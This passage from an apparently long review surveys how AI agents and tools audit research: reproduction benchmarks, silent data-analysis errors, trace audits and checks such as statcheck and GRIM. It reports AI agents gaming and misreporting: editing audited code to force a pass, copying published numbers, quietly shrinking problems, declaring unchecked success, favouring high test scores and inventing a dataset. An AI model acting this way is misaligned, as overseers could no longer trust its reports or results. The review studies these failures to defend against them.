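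Shen and colleagues let their auditing agent correct file paths and environment settings but forbid any change to the method or the reported algorithm. Some repairs are harder to classify, such as replacing a function that no longer exists with one that works slightly differently. *Automating Computational Reproducibility in Social Science* (2026) tests AI repairs on a synthetic set of R analyses with different kinds of errors, and checks whether each successful repair also restores the original results. This is a good test of a repairer when the right results are known, but in an audit they aren't, so the auditor can't treat agreement with the report as evidence that its repair was legitimate.

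Instructions alone don't reliably stop an agent from editing the code it audits. MechEvalAgent, the auditing agent built by Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026) in *The Story is Not the Science*, sometimes changed source files in early runs to justify a pass, although its instructions forbade this. They restricted its file access and used version control to catch changes, but when told to copy and rerun the exact code, it still occasionally altered the copy. It is safer to keep the original read-only, make every repair in a copy, and attach the list of edits to the verdict.

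An auditor that knows the expected number may also search for it. Alizadeh, Mosleh and colleagues (2026), in *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings*, tested two coding agents, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, on 221 tasks from 54 papers. In ten tasks the data or code was missing, so the right answer was that reproduction was impossible. Both agents got all ten right in every run when they had only the code and data. When the agents also had the published paper, accuracy on these tasks fell to 63% for Claude Code and 90% for Codex, because they tended to copy the number from the paper.

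In another test, the agents had the paper and were told to try defensible alternatives and choose the results closest to the published ones. Claude Code then reached 70% accuracy on the ten tasks and Codex 60%. Alizadeh and colleagues take this as evidence that the instruction misleads both agents, but Claude Code had already done slightly worse with the paper alone, so only Codex shows an added effect of the wording. All of these percentages are rough, since there were ten tasks with three runs each.

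The paper did help with the other tasks. It cut the share that Codex failed to complete from 17.8% to 12.2%, probably by explaining which files to run and in what order. An auditor can keep most of that benefit by reading the methods with the results removed.

### Three different checks

Re-execution shows that the author's code, run on the author's data, gives the reported numbers, but not that the code does what the report describes. A script that only prints "6.2" passes if the report gives that number. Deleting saved results will not catch this, because the number is in the code itself.

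One way to catch it is to search the code for results typed in as numbers rather than calculated. *Read the Paper, Write the Code* (Kohler, Zollikofer and colleagues, 2026) audits its own agents' scripts this way. Another is to change the data. If the checker shuffles the drug and placebo labels, the estimated effect should drop to around zero. If it stays at 6.2, the code is not using the labels.

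A second check compares the code with the described method. In a case from Shen and colleagues, a machine-written paper credited its improved predictions to one way of adding features to a model, while the code used another. The code ran without trouble, so finding the mismatch required reading both the code and the paper. A language model usually does that reading, so the check is partly impression-based, although the model can point to the lines that support its verdict.

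Independent re-analysis goes further and answers the same question from the data with new code. The new code is unlikely to repeat the author's coding mistakes unless the same model writes both versions. In an example from Bai and colleagues, an AI research agent had reported a correlation of 0.66. MechEvalAgent followed the stated procedure three times and got 0.72 each time, outside the allowed 5%. The research agent had used only the first 20 examples without saying so. Rerunning the original code would probably have returned 0.66 again.

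The three checks respond differently to the same fault:

| Fault in the trial report | Re-execution | Code against method | Independent re-analysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| The script prints a typed-in 6.2 | Pass | Fail | Fail, unless 6.2 happens to be right |
| The code departs from the described method | Pass | Fail | Fail, if the departure changes the result |
| The described method is wrong for the question | Pass | Pass | Pass, if the new code follows the description |
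| A cleaned data file is missing | Inconclusive | Pass or fail | Pass or fail, if the raw data exist |

A faithful rerun won't reveal mistakes of the third kind, so they need separate checks. Disagreement in the last column is also harder to interpret than in the first, because a report may leave out a choice that two competent analysts would make differently. If a re-analysis gives 5.9 instead of 6.2, the cause may be an error or only an unstated choice, and the verdict should be inconclusive until someone finds out which.

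### Where agents stand on published papers

Agents quickly became good at re-running published analyses. CORE-Bench, a 2024 benchmark, asked them to reproduce published results using code and data from CodeOcean, a platform where authors deposit their work in ready-to-run form. According to Alizadeh and colleagues, the best agent at the benchmark's launch, which used GPT-4o, solved 19% of the hardest tasks, and an agent using Claude Opus 4.1 later solved 51%. In their own 2026 test, Claude Code and Codex both scored 100% on the benchmark's 28 social-science papers.

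The perfect scores depended partly on titles, authors and other identifying details. When the researchers removed these, Claude Code's score fell to 88.9% of tasks and Codex's to 76.5%. Codex also went from completing every task to failing outright on 16.7% of them. It may have been answering some questions from prior knowledge of the papers, without getting the code to run, but removing the details could also have broken something.

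Their new benchmark removes identifying details from the start and uses ordinary replication packages, many with missing software dependencies or hard-coded paths. Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.6 solved 93.4% of the 221 tasks, and Codex with GPT-5.3-Codex solved 62.1%. Claude Code got every task right for 78.0% of papers, and Codex did so for 35.8%. Much of the gap came from repairs. Claude Code got every replication package running, while Codex gave no answer for 17.8% of tasks.

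These scores measure the agents' ability rather than the reproducibility of the literature, because the researchers kept only results they had reproduced identically in three manual runs, apart from the ten impossible tasks. When an agent acts as a judge, every wrong answer on the other 211 tasks is therefore a potential false reject. Claude Code's rate of potential false rejects works out at about 7%, which is low enough to be useful but high enough that a person should check a failed reproduction before blaming the author.

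Rating the reproducibility of a whole paper has proved harder. On REPRO-Bench, which tests this on social-science papers, the best earlier accuracy that Alizadeh and colleagues cite is 36.6%. Cui reports a 21.9% relative improvement over the strongest earlier system. If that is the system Alizadeh and colleagues cite, the new accuracy is about 45%.

Kohler and colleagues had agents independently re-analyze the data from 48 economics and political-science papers whose results people had already reproduced. One model extracted the methods and made copies of the tables with every number removed. The agents then wrote new code to fill in the tables from the data, without access to the paper, its results or the original code. In early versions where the agents could see the results, they often copied them.

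The three best agents produced coefficients with the same sign as the originals 85% to 91% of the time. For the best, GPT-5.4 in the open-source program OpenCode, over 80% of coefficients were within 1.96 original standard errors of the original values. That tolerance is generous, because a standard error describes how much an estimate would vary between different samples. Here the sample is the same, so a correct re-analysis should agree much more closely.

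Even with this tolerance, up to a fifth of the coefficients in papers known to be reproducible would fail. Kohler and colleagues traced most errors to incomplete descriptions of methods in the papers, and fewer to the agents. They graded each number by its percentage deviation, with an A for up to 2%, a B for up to 20%, and an E for anything with the wrong sign. A judge could use such grades to separate near-misses, which may reflect an unstated choice, from results with the wrong sign.

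The most recent models do better still in at least one field. Du, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Reimagining computational quantum research with AI scientists*, gave agents a full paper and asked them to rebuild the method and reproduce one figure. Claude Code with Opus 5.5 succeeded on about 93% of 59 papers. Other combinations of agent and model did much worse, down to 19%. Some agents replaced the required computation with one that needed less compute, reduced the size of the problem without saying so, or declared success without comparing their result with the paper.

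The 93% comes from a cleaned set of papers. In 18 of the original 60, the paper, the code and the results disagreed. Experts corrected the cases they could resolve and dropped the one they could not. The dropped paper reported a variance of 0.49 for a quantity between 0 and 1, whose variance cannot exceed 0.25, so a reader could have found the error without running anything.

### Auditing machine-written research

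A judge auditing a report has to reproduce its numbers and also decide whether its claims follow from the code. Shen and colleagues' system, ReAgent, re-runs the code and compares it with the paper's method. It first turns each claim in a paper into a "claim contract", which records the claim's type, location and reported result, along with the components, datasets, metrics and settings involved.

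In the static stage, ReAgent runs no code. It reads the instructions and configuration files to learn how the repository works, then reads the relevant code and links each contract to the parts that should implement it. This can reveal a missing method or a setting that differs from the paper. For claims that need a run, ReAgent specifies the resources, the expected output and the evidence to collect.

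In the dynamic stage, one agent plans each run, another carries it out, and the first then decides whether the evidence is sufficient or the plan needs to change. ReAgent labels each claim it tests by running code as Matched, Mismatched, Blocked or Not Reproduced. In the case where the supposed trained model was a web page, ReAgent could run only the final evaluation and got an image-quality score of 30.66, compared with 32.24 in the paper. It returned Blocked because it could not tell whether the paper was wrong without the model.

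The test set was the 96 auditable repositories out of the 188 mentioned earlier, all produced by an automated research system called AutoSOTA. To establish the right answers, three of the paper's authors examined possible faults proposed by Claude models, rechecked repositories with no proposed faults, and reviewed the run records. They found at least one mismatch between paper and code in 28 repositories. The most common mismatches were code that departed substantially from the described method (10) and test data that leaked into training or tuning (7). Only one repository had hard-coded results.

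The reported numbers reproduced in 33 repositories, but in 8 of them the code did not match the paper, so re-execution alone would have wrongly accepted those 8. ReAgent's static stage caught 7 of them.

Shen and colleagues compared ReAgent with Codex, which received the same material, and with Static-Audit, which was adapted from an earlier tool for finding methodological faults. All three used GPT-5.4. The false-alarm figures below are calculated from the published accuracy, recall and F1 scores.

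| | Static-Audit | Codex | ReAgent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mismatched repositories found (of 28) | 28 | 19 | 23 |
| False alarms (of 68 consistent repositories) | 66 | 47 | 16 |
| Accuracy of the static verdict | 31% | 42% | 78% |
| Experiments run to completion | not tested | 60% | 76% |
| Accuracy of the dynamic verdict | not tested | 79% | 91% |
| Both verdicts right | not tested | 35% | 71% |

ReAgent is clearly better than the alternatives, but its static accuracy looks less impressive when compared with a rule that never reports a problem, which would be right for 68 of the 96 repositories (71%). Of the 39 repositories ReAgent flagged, 16 were fine, so a flag justifies a closer look but doesn't establish a problem. The dynamic scores treat Blocked the same as Mismatched because neither supports the claim. This suits auditing the evidence but not scoring authors. All the repositories came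 from one system, and from the half that could be audited, so the rates may differ elsewhere.

MechEvalAgent covers a wider range of questions. Bai and colleagues applied it to mechanistic interpretability, the study of how neural networks work internally, where researchers can often test a claim by running another experiment. The 30 research outputs were ten attempts by an AI agent to replicate known findings, ten open-ended investigations by an AI agent, and ten repositories by human researchers. Each included code, data, a plan, and a report.

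MechEvalAgent, which is built on Claude Code, answers a checklist of yes-or-no questions about coherence, reproducibility and generalizability. For coherence, it checks whether the conclusions match the results and the code follows the plan. For reproducibility, it runs the code, and a fresh session without access to the report tries to obtain the same results from the plan and code. Another agent compares the results, allowing a 5% deviation. For generalizability, MechEvalAgent tests whether the finding holds for a new model or new data. The main analysis used three runs per output and counted a checklist item as passed only if it passed every time.

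MechEvalAgent's answers agreed with those of human experts more than 80% of the time. It found 67 of the 87 failures that the experts identified (77%) and flagged another 51 that they had not. If the experts' list were complete, 57% of its 118 flags would be correct, but the list probably was not complete. In one repository, MechEvalAgent noticed that the code for two reported experiments was missing, while the expert wrote only that parts of the results were not implemented. But some of the 51 extra flags reflect different readings of the checklist, especially the item on redundant code, where agreement was only 30% to 40%. The 20 failures that only humans found included a reported average that came from a single task.

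The experts were three of the paper's own authors, and nobody outside the team has confirmed the 51 extra issues. Only one expert assessed each output, so there is no way to tell how often two would have agreed. The experts also gave the agent's explanations average scores above 4.7 out of 5. The time saving is easier to accept. People took 2.2 hours per output on average, while the agent usually needed less than 30 minutes for machine-written work and about an hour for human repositories.

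Bai and colleagues measured what running the code contributes by testing two restricted versions. One read only the final report, and the other could read the whole repository but not run it. Agreement with the experts fell to about 45% on average, which is worse than chance on yes-or-no questions, because the restricted versions answered "fail" too often.

Part of this drop comes from the checklist's questions. The checklist includes, for example, whether a block of code runs without error, which nobody can reliably determine by reading. The restricted versions had to choose pass or fail even when they could not determine the answer. Their low agreement is good evidence that a judge needs to run code to answer questions about running code, but weaker evidence of how well a model can judge a report's reasoning by reading it.

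## Errors in analyses that run cleanly

Rerunning code on the same data repeats every step, including the wrong ones. The script behind the delivery report drops every parcel still in transit, so a rerun drops them again and returns the same 3.6 days. A missing file or a misspelled function name stops the program, so somebody notices. A silent error raises no exception and leaves a plausible result, so rerunning the code doesn't reveal it.

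AI agents make many such errors. *Fail Loudly* (Yan, Deng and colleagues, 2026) examined 580 zero-scoring runs of DS-STAR, a data-analysis agent that repeatedly verifies its own plan. In 405 of them (69.8%), the agent delivered a normal-looking wrong result without reporting any failure.

### Kinds of silent error

| Kind | Example |
|---|---|
| Wrong source or population | A report on all customers uses a file that lists only the active ones |
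| Wrong join | An order that went out in two parcels counts twice |
| Wrong variable meaning or unit | The code averages weights in pounds and kilograms as if all were kilograms |
| Wrong statistic | The question asks for revenue per customer, and the code computes total revenue |
| Data leakage | A model that predicts hospital readmission uses a column that staff fill in after readmission |
| Unsupported conclusion | Sales rose after an advertising campaign, and the report credits the campaign without looking at regions that had none |

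A join combines two tables by matching rows on a shared column, such as an order number. Data leakage means that a model has access to information it wouldn't have in real use, such as the test answers, so its measured accuracy is too high.

Some errors of meaning take expert knowledge to spot. Kuznetsov, Pantiukhin and colleagues (2026), in *From FAIR to AWARE*, catalogued 28 incidents from four agent systems that their group runs on climate data. In one, the agent subtracted a reanalysis (a reconstruction of past weather that blends a model with observations) from a climate model's future output and reported the difference as climate change. Suppose the climate model runs a degree too warm, so the past averages 15°C in the model and 14°C in the reanalysis. If the model's future averages 17°C, the projected warming is 2°C, but the agent's subtraction gives 3°C. Both datasets were correct,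 and the mistake was found only in review.

Errors of population often arise over a long session, when an agent drops a filter or definition from an earlier step. *LongDS-Bench* (Xu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on 68 analysis tasks, each with about 33 successive requests. A request might change a cutoff temporarily or return to the scores from twelve steps earlier. Accuracy dropped by nearly 47 percentage points between the first and last tenth of a task. Between 52% and 69% of failures, depending on the model, came from losing track of the analysis or carrying forward an earlier mistake.

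Better models seem to make their errors at later stages of the analysis. Shi, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLMs Ready for Scientific Discovery?*, tested 15 models on synthetic datasets whose hidden equations were known, so a program could compute the right answers. GPT-5.4 answered 95% of the open-ended descriptive questions correctly, but only 53% of the causal and 35% of the predictive ones. Stronger models more often found the right scope and variables, but still chose unsuitable procedures and drew conclusions the evidence did not support.

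Rechtorík, Dušek and Kasner (2026), in *Can LLM Coding Agents Reason About Time Series?*, also found that agents that wrote code often picked a suitable statistical test and then misread its output. This finding is based on labels from a model judge, which agreed with human labels 90% of the time on 36 examples, but the two human annotators agreed with each other only moderately.

### A join that inflates revenue

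Suppose a shop wants to know its revenue for March. One table holds the order amounts and another holds the dispatch date of each parcel, so the analyst joins them on the order number and adds up the amounts. All the parcels below were dispatched in March.

| Order | Amount | Parcels (rows after the join) | Amount counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 101 | £200 | 3 | £600 |
| 102 | £50 | 1 | £50 |
| 103 | £120 | 2 | £240 |
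| 104 | £80 | 1 | £80 |
| Total | £450 | 7 | £970 |

The join returned one row for every matching pair, as joins do. The error is easy to notice in a table this small. But suppose there are 10,000 orders worth £500,000 in total, and 800 of them, averaging £120 each, were sent in two parcels. The same mistake gives a total of £596,000, and a reader could attribute the extra 19% to a good month.

Two simple checks catch this error. A row-count check compares the number of rows before and after the join, here 4 and 7. A key-uniqueness check, run before the join, tests whether each order number appears only once in the parcel table. It fails here because the table has 7 rows but only 4 different order numbers. Reducing the parcel table to one row per order before the join, for example by keeping the first dispatch date, fixes the error.

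The row-count check can miss the error if another fault cancels it. Suppose order 101 went out in two parcels and order 103 has no parcel record. The join duplicates order 101 and drops order 103, so four rows go in and four come out, but the total is £530. The key-uniqueness check still catches the duplicate, and a check for unmatched orders catches the missing one. Someone has to specify what a row should represent, though, because an analyst counting parcels needs one row per parcel and the duplicate would be correct.

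### Checking each step as the agent works

Yan and colleagues built RADAR, software that sits between an agent and its data and automatically runs checks of this kind. The agent submits its steps as typed operations, which have named arguments that a program can inspect. The eight types of operation find files, run shell commands, load one table, stack several tables, inspect columns (Probe), run a database query (Query), run Python code, and submit the answer. The agent declares the inputs of each query or Python step, and RADAR records what each operation returned, such as the columns and row count of a new table.

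Before a query runs, RADAR compares it with these records. It rejects any column name that isn't in a known table. If a query joins two tables of several rows without a pairing condition, RADAR prompts the agent to add one or to confirm that every combination is intended. One task required putting two top-five rankings side by side. A baseline agent joined them without a condition and produced a neat table of 25 rows. RADAR rejected the same join, and the agent then paired the entries by rank.

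The rule for filter values requires stronger evidence. Suppose a query selects rows where the country is "United States", but the column contains only "USA" and "Canada". RADAR rejects the query and returns the actual values, but only if Probe has already listed every value in the column. The list is complete if Probe's count of distinct non-missing values is above zero, is no higher than a set limit, and equals the number of different values listed, with no repeats. Without a complete list, the check is inconclusive in this report's terms, and RADAR skips it and lets the query run, because a value missing from a preview may still occur further down the table.

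Yan and colleagues ran both systems on 1,054 tasks from three benchmarks and sorted the zero-scored runs by type of error:

| | DS-STAR | RADAR |
|---|---|---|
| Silent errors | 405 | 289 |
| No result delivered | 84 | 24 |
| Silent errors, share of delivered results | 41.8% | 28.1% |
| Wrong transformation, share of delivered results | 12.4% | 3.7% |
| Wrong scope or selection, share of delivered results | 17.6% | 15.6% |

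Silent errors fell by 28.6%, mostly because transformation errors, which include errors in joins, fell from about 120 to about 38. Scope and selection errors fell only from about 171 to about 161.

This is probably because RADAR can detect only conflicts between an operation and the data. A bad join shows up in the row counts. But if the question means the fiscal quarter and the agent filters by calendar quarter, the column and dates exist and the query returns a sensible number of rows. Detecting the error requires interpreting the question, which RADAR deliberately leaves to the language model.

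The checks also depend on what the agent has seen. When Yan and colleagues turned off the checks and feedback, silent errors rose from 289 to 377. When they instead kept the checks but gave the agent no initial evidence from the files, silent errors rose to 409, about as many as DS-STAR made. RADAR cost less than DS-STAR on the benchmark where they report costs ($1.16 against $3.47 for 104 tasks). The audit covered only runs that scored zero, so it misses silent errors in answers that were partly correct, or correct but reached by a wrong method.

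### Errors that show only cell by cell

Many silent errors happen during data preparation, before the analysis starts. In *Agentic coding without the cloud*, Nixon, Wright and colleagues (2026) tested eight open-weight models, which researchers can run on their own computers, on data from Next Steps. This study has followed a group of people in England from age 14 to 32. The models had to write R code for 20 preparation tasks that create 102 variables, such as ethnicity, household income and body mass index (BMI). Experienced researchers had already prepared the same variables, and a program compared the two versions cell by cell.

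The best model, Gemma 4 31B, produced 85.9% of the variables correctly, and the worst that produced any valid output, Ministral 3 14B, produced 52.6%. Ministral's scripts ran without warnings and its variables looked well formed, but the cell-by-cell comparison revealed errors that nothing else had. In the income variable, it coded some missing values as 1 instead of −1, so people with no recorded income appeared to have an income.

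To measure the consequences, Nixon and colleagues ran the same simple regressions on each version of the data. Gemma's data gave exactly the reference results. With Ministral's data, the coefficient for ethnicity (White versus Black African) in the income regression rose from £54 to £165, and its 95% interval, which had included zero, now ran from £106 to £224. The coefficient for being in paid work at 19 changed sign, from −£39 to +£11. Ministral also filled in missing values for sex in the wrong order, but this moved the coefficient for BMI only from −0.68 to −0.66.

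Cell-by-cell comparison can miss errors. A categorical variable counted as correct if 95% of its cells matched, so a model could miscode everyone in a group that makes up 3% of the sample and still pass. The comparison can also reject reasonable work. For ethnicity, Gemma used the category labels from earlier surveys, while the reference used the broader labels from later ones. Much of the disagreement concerned how to code missing values. When Nixon and colleagues excluded missing values, the share of Gemma's variables that passed rose from 86.2% to 94.4%.

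The bigger limitation is that the comparison needs a finished dataset prepared by people, who can also make mistakes. Someone auditing a new report rarely has such a dataset and has to look for other evidence of error.

### Auditing the computation behind an answer

One source of evidence is the trace, the record of how the agent got its answer. *Trace Integrity for LLM Data Agents* (Dutta and Moharir, 2026) proposes auditing the trace separately from the answer. In its example, an agent is asked which region had the highest average revenue per active customer last quarter, excluding trial accounts. The agent can confidently name a region after summing revenue instead of averaging it, or after leaving the trial accounts in.

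They require a trace to be explicit, executable, valid for the tables that exist, faithful to the operations the question asks for, replayable, consistent with the final answer, and open to inspection. A trace can be replayable without being faithful. For example, a query that sums where it should average gives the same wrong number every time it runs.

To make faithfulness checkable, the agent writes an execution contract before it sees any results. The contract for the revenue question lists the two tables, the customer number that joins them, the filters for active and non-trial accounts, the dates, the grouping by region, and the numerator and denominator of the average. A program can then check that the query contains the filter that excludes trial accounts. But if the agent misunderstands the question, the contract and the query will probably match and both be wrong.

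Dutta and Moharir tested Claude Haiku 4.5 on 100 database questions with three prompts. They compared each generated query's operations with those of a reference query and counted how many correct answers came from a trace that failed.

| Prompt | Correct answers | Correct answers with a failed trace |
|---|---|---|
| Write the query directly | 20 | 11 (55%) |
| Summarise the steps first | 22 | 13 (59%) |
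| Write a contract first | 24 | 11 (46%) |

A wrong query can return the right answer by luck. If no trial account bought anything last quarter, a query that forgets to exclude trial accounts still gives the right answer, but it may give a wrong one next quarter. The samples are too small to rank the prompts, since the 95% interval for the contract prompt runs from 26% to 67%. The measured error rates are also higher than the true ones, because the program flags some valid queries that it can't prove equivalent to the reference. Outside a benchmark, there is usually no reference query to compare with.

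### Checks that need no reference answer

An invariant is a condition that must hold whatever the data contain. For example, percentages of a whole add up to 100, the sizes of the drug and placebo groups add up to the number of patients, and an order table has the same total before and after a join. A program can test such conditions during the analysis and stop when one fails. Kuznetsov and colleagues recommend these tests together with checks of the code before it runs and a critical review afterwards.

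Many wrong analyses satisfy every invariant anyone thought to write, such as one that correctly computes a mean over the wrong group of patients. Tests also tend to cover single components and miss the connections between them. *When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) studies silent failures in a personal-assistant system that ran about 40 scheduled jobs and had 4,286 unit tests. Some failures lasted 60 days, and the longest-lived occurred between components, where no test ran. In the most dangerous kind, the language model turned an error into a fluent, plausible story for the user. The study covers only one system, which wasn't doing data analysis, but an analysis that passes files between scripts has the same weak points.

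A perturbation test, such as the label shuffle in the previous section, changes the input in a way that has a predictable effect on the output. In the revenue example, adding £100 to order 101 should raise the total by £100. The faulty analysis raises it by £300 because it counts the order three times. The test has to change an order that the analysis counts more than once, since adding £100 to order 102, which went out in one parcel, gives the expected result. Perturbations also miss errors that multiply every value by a constant. If the code treats weights in pounds as kilograms, doubling every weight still doubles the mean.

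Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025), in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, tested how AI systems that run whole research projects choose which results to publish. They took five experiments from a project, ranked from best to worst, and reversed the order of their test scores while keeping the training and validation scores. A system that chose properly would ignore the test scores and pick the same experiment as before. Both systems tested, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, systematically favoured experiments with high test scores, which inflates the reported accuracy.

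A planted signal is a change the checker makes to the data because it must affect a sound analysis in a known way. To detect data leakage, Luo and colleagues randomly flipped 20% or 30% of the labels in a test set. With 30% flipped, even a model that has learned the true rule perfectly will match only about 70% of the labels. A score well above 70% suggests that the system had access to the test labels.

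Neither system turned out to be looking at them. One of Agent Laboratory's 20 runs scored 71.0%, above its 70% ceiling. The system's code used only part of the data, which its paper did not mention. On a subset of 1,000 rows, for example, chance alone would move the score by nearly 3 points either way. In another run the system invented a dataset and scored 66% on it. That score was below the ceiling set by the planted noise, so it did not reveal the problem, which the researchers found by inspecting the run. A small leak can go undetected in the same way, since a weak model whose score rises from 60% to 68% because of the leak is still under 70%.

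Independent re-analysis, described in the previous section, can catch faults that nobody anticipated, because it doesn't need a list of faults to check. It still misses mistakes that both analysts make, and a loose tolerance makes it accept more faulty analyses. Kuznetsov and colleagues describe an evaluation by Zhou and colleagues in which an agent analysing the water balance of river basins failed to weight each grid cell by the fraction of the cell that is land. Its results were within a few per cent of the reference, so they might well have passed with a 5% tolerance.

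In that evaluation, restricting the same models to a catalogue of validated tools raised the share of tasks they solved at the first attempt from about 5% to 82%. Most error detectors are unlikely to work as well as this kind of prevention. However, the evaluation had only seven tasks, all in hydrology, and validated tools exist only for computations that someone has already standardised.

### What a reader of the paper can find

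Researchers can measure how well a judge finds flaws by planting some in good work and counting how many the judge reports. The planted changes have to be actual flaws. *Tampered ML* (2026) plants methodological flaws in published experiment designs, shows people the original and altered versions side by side, and then asks them whether the flaw was valid, ambiguous or invalid.

Judges that read only the paper miss many planted errors. In *ProReviewer* (2026), the best reviewing system mentioned the error in 27% of 115 papers that each had one altered finding, result or conclusion. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026), the Stanford Agentic Reviewer found 41% of the errors planted in astrophysics papers, and another system found about 71%. The Stanford system found 53% of the numerical errors but only 9% of the citation errors. The rates differ partly because some errors are harder to see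 in the paper. A careful reader can notice a number that contradicts another on the same page but usually can't notice a bad join.

Some methodological flaws can also be detected from a paper's text. In *Can Large Language Models Detect Methodological Flaws?* (2026), several models identified data leakage in a gesture recognition study from the publication alone, though this is a single case in which the published description revealed the leak. But *Jr. AI Scientist and Its Risk Report* (2025) points out that an AI reviewer with only the text could not tell if every ablation study (an experiment that removes one component at a time) had been invented.

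Luo and colleagues measured what logs and code add when checking research by AI systems for four problems: favouring easy benchmarks, data leakage, misuse of metrics, and reporting only the experiments that turned out well. To rule out memorised answers, they invented a task in which a system must learn a hidden rule that accepts or rejects sequences of coloured shapes. They built a separate experiment for each problem, changing only the feature under study.

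For the benchmark problem, each system chose four of 20 datasets of graded difficulty. The datasets were named with random codes, so the best previous scores were the only clue to their difficulty. The AI Scientist v2 took 47% of its choices from the easiest group when it could see those scores, and 18% when it could not. Agent Laboratory took the first four datasets on the list in 82% of runs, whatever their difficulty. The final paper might not show how either system made its choices, because it would just list four datasets.

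A language-model auditor then judged whether such problems were present. Given only the paper, it was right 51% of the time, about what guessing would achieve if half the cases were faulty. When it also had the logs and code, its accuracy rose to 74%, and its F1 score, which combines the share of problems found with the share of flags that are correct, rose from 0.48 to 0.75. The logs helped most with benchmark choice, selective reporting and metrics, because they show the decisions and discarded experiments. The code helped with faulty implementations and with evaluations that differed from the description.

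A person still needs to confirm the findings of an auditor that is wrong in one case out of four. The results also come from two systems working on machine-learning tasks. Scientists who compared human and AI reviews for *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) made similar observations about papers in Nature-family journals. One wrote that an AI reviewer had found a computational bias in the code that nobody could have found from the manuscript. Luo and colleagues recommend that journals require logs and code for all AI-generated research. The logs would have to come directly from the system that ran the experiments, because an author who can edit them can delete the experiments that failed.

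## Recomputing reported statistics

An auditor often has only the finished paper, not the logs, code or data. A program can still check some of the reported numbers against each other. For example, a p-value can usually be recomputed from the test statistic and degrees of freedom, and an average of whole numbers can take only certain values for a given sample size.

### P-values

A p-value is the probability of getting a result at least as extreme as the observed one if there were no real effect. For a t-test, a common way of comparing two averages, it depends on the test statistic t and the degrees of freedom, which grow with the sample size. The free package statcheck, written for the statistics language R, recomputes p-values from these numbers. As Nuijten, Hartgerink and colleagues describe in *The prevalence of statistical reporting errors in psychology (1985–2013)* (2015), it converts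 an article to plain text, finds results in American Psychological Association (APA) format, recalculates each p-value, and compares it with the reported one.

Suppose an article reports "t(28) = 1.80, p = .04". The recalculation is:

p = 2 × P(T₂₈ ≥ 1.80) ≈ .08

where T₂₈ follows the t distribution with 28 degrees of freedom. The factor of 2 is there because a two-sided test counts extreme results in both directions. The reported .04 doesn't match, and the mismatch crosses the usual .05 threshold for significance, so statcheck marks it as a gross inconsistency. But if the researchers had predicted the direction of the effect and run a one-sided test, the p-value would be half as large, about .04, and the report would be correct. The flag is a question for the authors, not proof of an error.

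To allow for one-sided tests, statcheck can search the article for "one-tailed", "one-sided" or "directional". If it finds one of these words and the reported p-value is consistent with a one-sided test, it clears the flag. Because the search covers the whole article, a one-sided test in another experiment could clear a real error. When an effect went against the prediction, the correct one-sided p-value is large, for example 1 − .04 = .96, and statcheck wrongly flags it, according to its manual, *What statcheck Can and Cannot Do*.

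The comparison allows for rounding. A t reported as 2.0 with 28 degrees of freedom could have been anywhere from 1.95 to 2.05 before rounding, which gives p-values from .0613 to .0498. A reported "p < .05" therefore passes, even though a t of exactly 2.0 gives p = .055.

Even a real mismatch doesn't show which number is wrong. In an example from Nuijten and colleagues, an author types "F(2, 56) = 1.203, p < .001" instead of 12.03, so the p-value is right and the test statistic is wrong.

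### Means and standard deviations

The GRIM test (granularity-related inconsistency of means) checks averages of whole-number data, such as answers on a scale from 1 to 7. It uses the mean M and the number of responses n. Whole-number responses add up to a whole number, so M must equal some whole number divided by n, after rounding.

A reported mean of 3.47 from 25 whole-number responses is impossible. The responses would sum to 25 × 3.47 = 86.75, which is not a whole number, and the nearest possible sums, 86 and 87, give means of 3.44 and 3.48.

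A mean that looks impossible can still be correct. If only 19 people answered the question, a sum of 66 gives 66/19 ≈ 3.47. Or the score may be an average over four questions per person, in which case there are 100 answers and a total of 347 gives exactly 3.47.

GRIM loses power as the number of answers grows. A mean reported to two decimal places has 100 possible endings, and 25 answers can produce only 25 of them, so the test would catch about 75% of random errors. With 90 answers it would catch about 10%. With 100 or more, every two-decimal mean is possible, so the verdict should be inconclusive, not a pass. Percentages with one decimal place remain testable up to 1,000 people because they are proportions with three decimal places (12.8% is 0.128). In the trial report, a claim that 12.8% of the 191 analysed patients on the drug had headaches would fail, because 24 patients are 12.6% and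 25 are 13.1%.

A related test, GRIMMER, covers standard deviations. The squares of whole numbers also add up to a whole number, and that sum follows from the mean and the standard deviation s:

Σx² = (n − 1)s² + nM²

Suppose the authors correct their mean to 3.48 and report a standard deviation of 1.20. After allowing for rounding, the squares would have to add up to something between 337.03 and 337.61, which is impossible because the sum must be a whole number. Allard, who worked on a simpler version of the test, says many of the impossible results in the work of the food researcher Brian Wansink were found using GRIMMER.

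### Reconstructing the sample

SPRITE (Sample Parameter Reconstruction via Iterative Techniques) searches for a set of responses that matches the reported mean, standard deviation, range and sample size. Suppose 25 people rate their pain from 1 to 7, with a mean of 1.48 and a standard deviation of 1.66. SPRITE might start with 13 ones and 12 twos, which have the right mean but too little spread. It then repeatedly raises one answer and lowers another by the same amount, which leaves the mean unchanged, until the standard deviation matches.

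Here, the only possible sample is 23 ones and two sevens. The reported numbers are possible, but the average is above 1 only because of two people, which a reader might not suspect. A standard deviation of 1.80 would be impossible. In less extreme cases, many different samples fit, and SPRITE shows what they have in common. If a random search finds no sample, the numbers may be impossible or the search may have stopped too early, so that result needs confirming. The R package *rsprite2*, available on CRAN, also handles averages over several questions and lets the user restrict how often particular answers occur.

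### Intervals and totals

An effect estimate, its 95% confidence interval and its p-value also depend on one another. If the estimate is roughly normally distributed, the standard error is the width of the interval divided by 3.92, and dividing the estimate by the standard error gives a z-score, which determines the p-value. For the blood-pressure result of 6.2 mmHg (3.1 to 9.3), the standard error is 6.2/3.92 ≈ 1.58 and z is 6.2/1.58 ≈ 3.92. The p-value is therefore about 0.0001, which agrees with the reported p < 0.001. The estimate is also in the middle of the interval, as it should be.

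For odds ratios and other ratios, analysts usually calculate the interval on a logarithmic scale, so the checker has to take logarithms first. An interval of 1.20 to 1.80 is symmetrical around an odds ratio of 1.50 on the ordinary scale, but its midpoint on the logarithmic scale is 1.47, so the numbers don't match. The mismatch may still be legitimate, since some methods produce intervals that are asymmetrical on that scale. Small samples need a multiplier larger than 3.92. Heavy rounding can also make the check useless. For example, an effect of 0.1 with an interval from 0.0 to 0.2 fits any p-value from about .0001 to .33.

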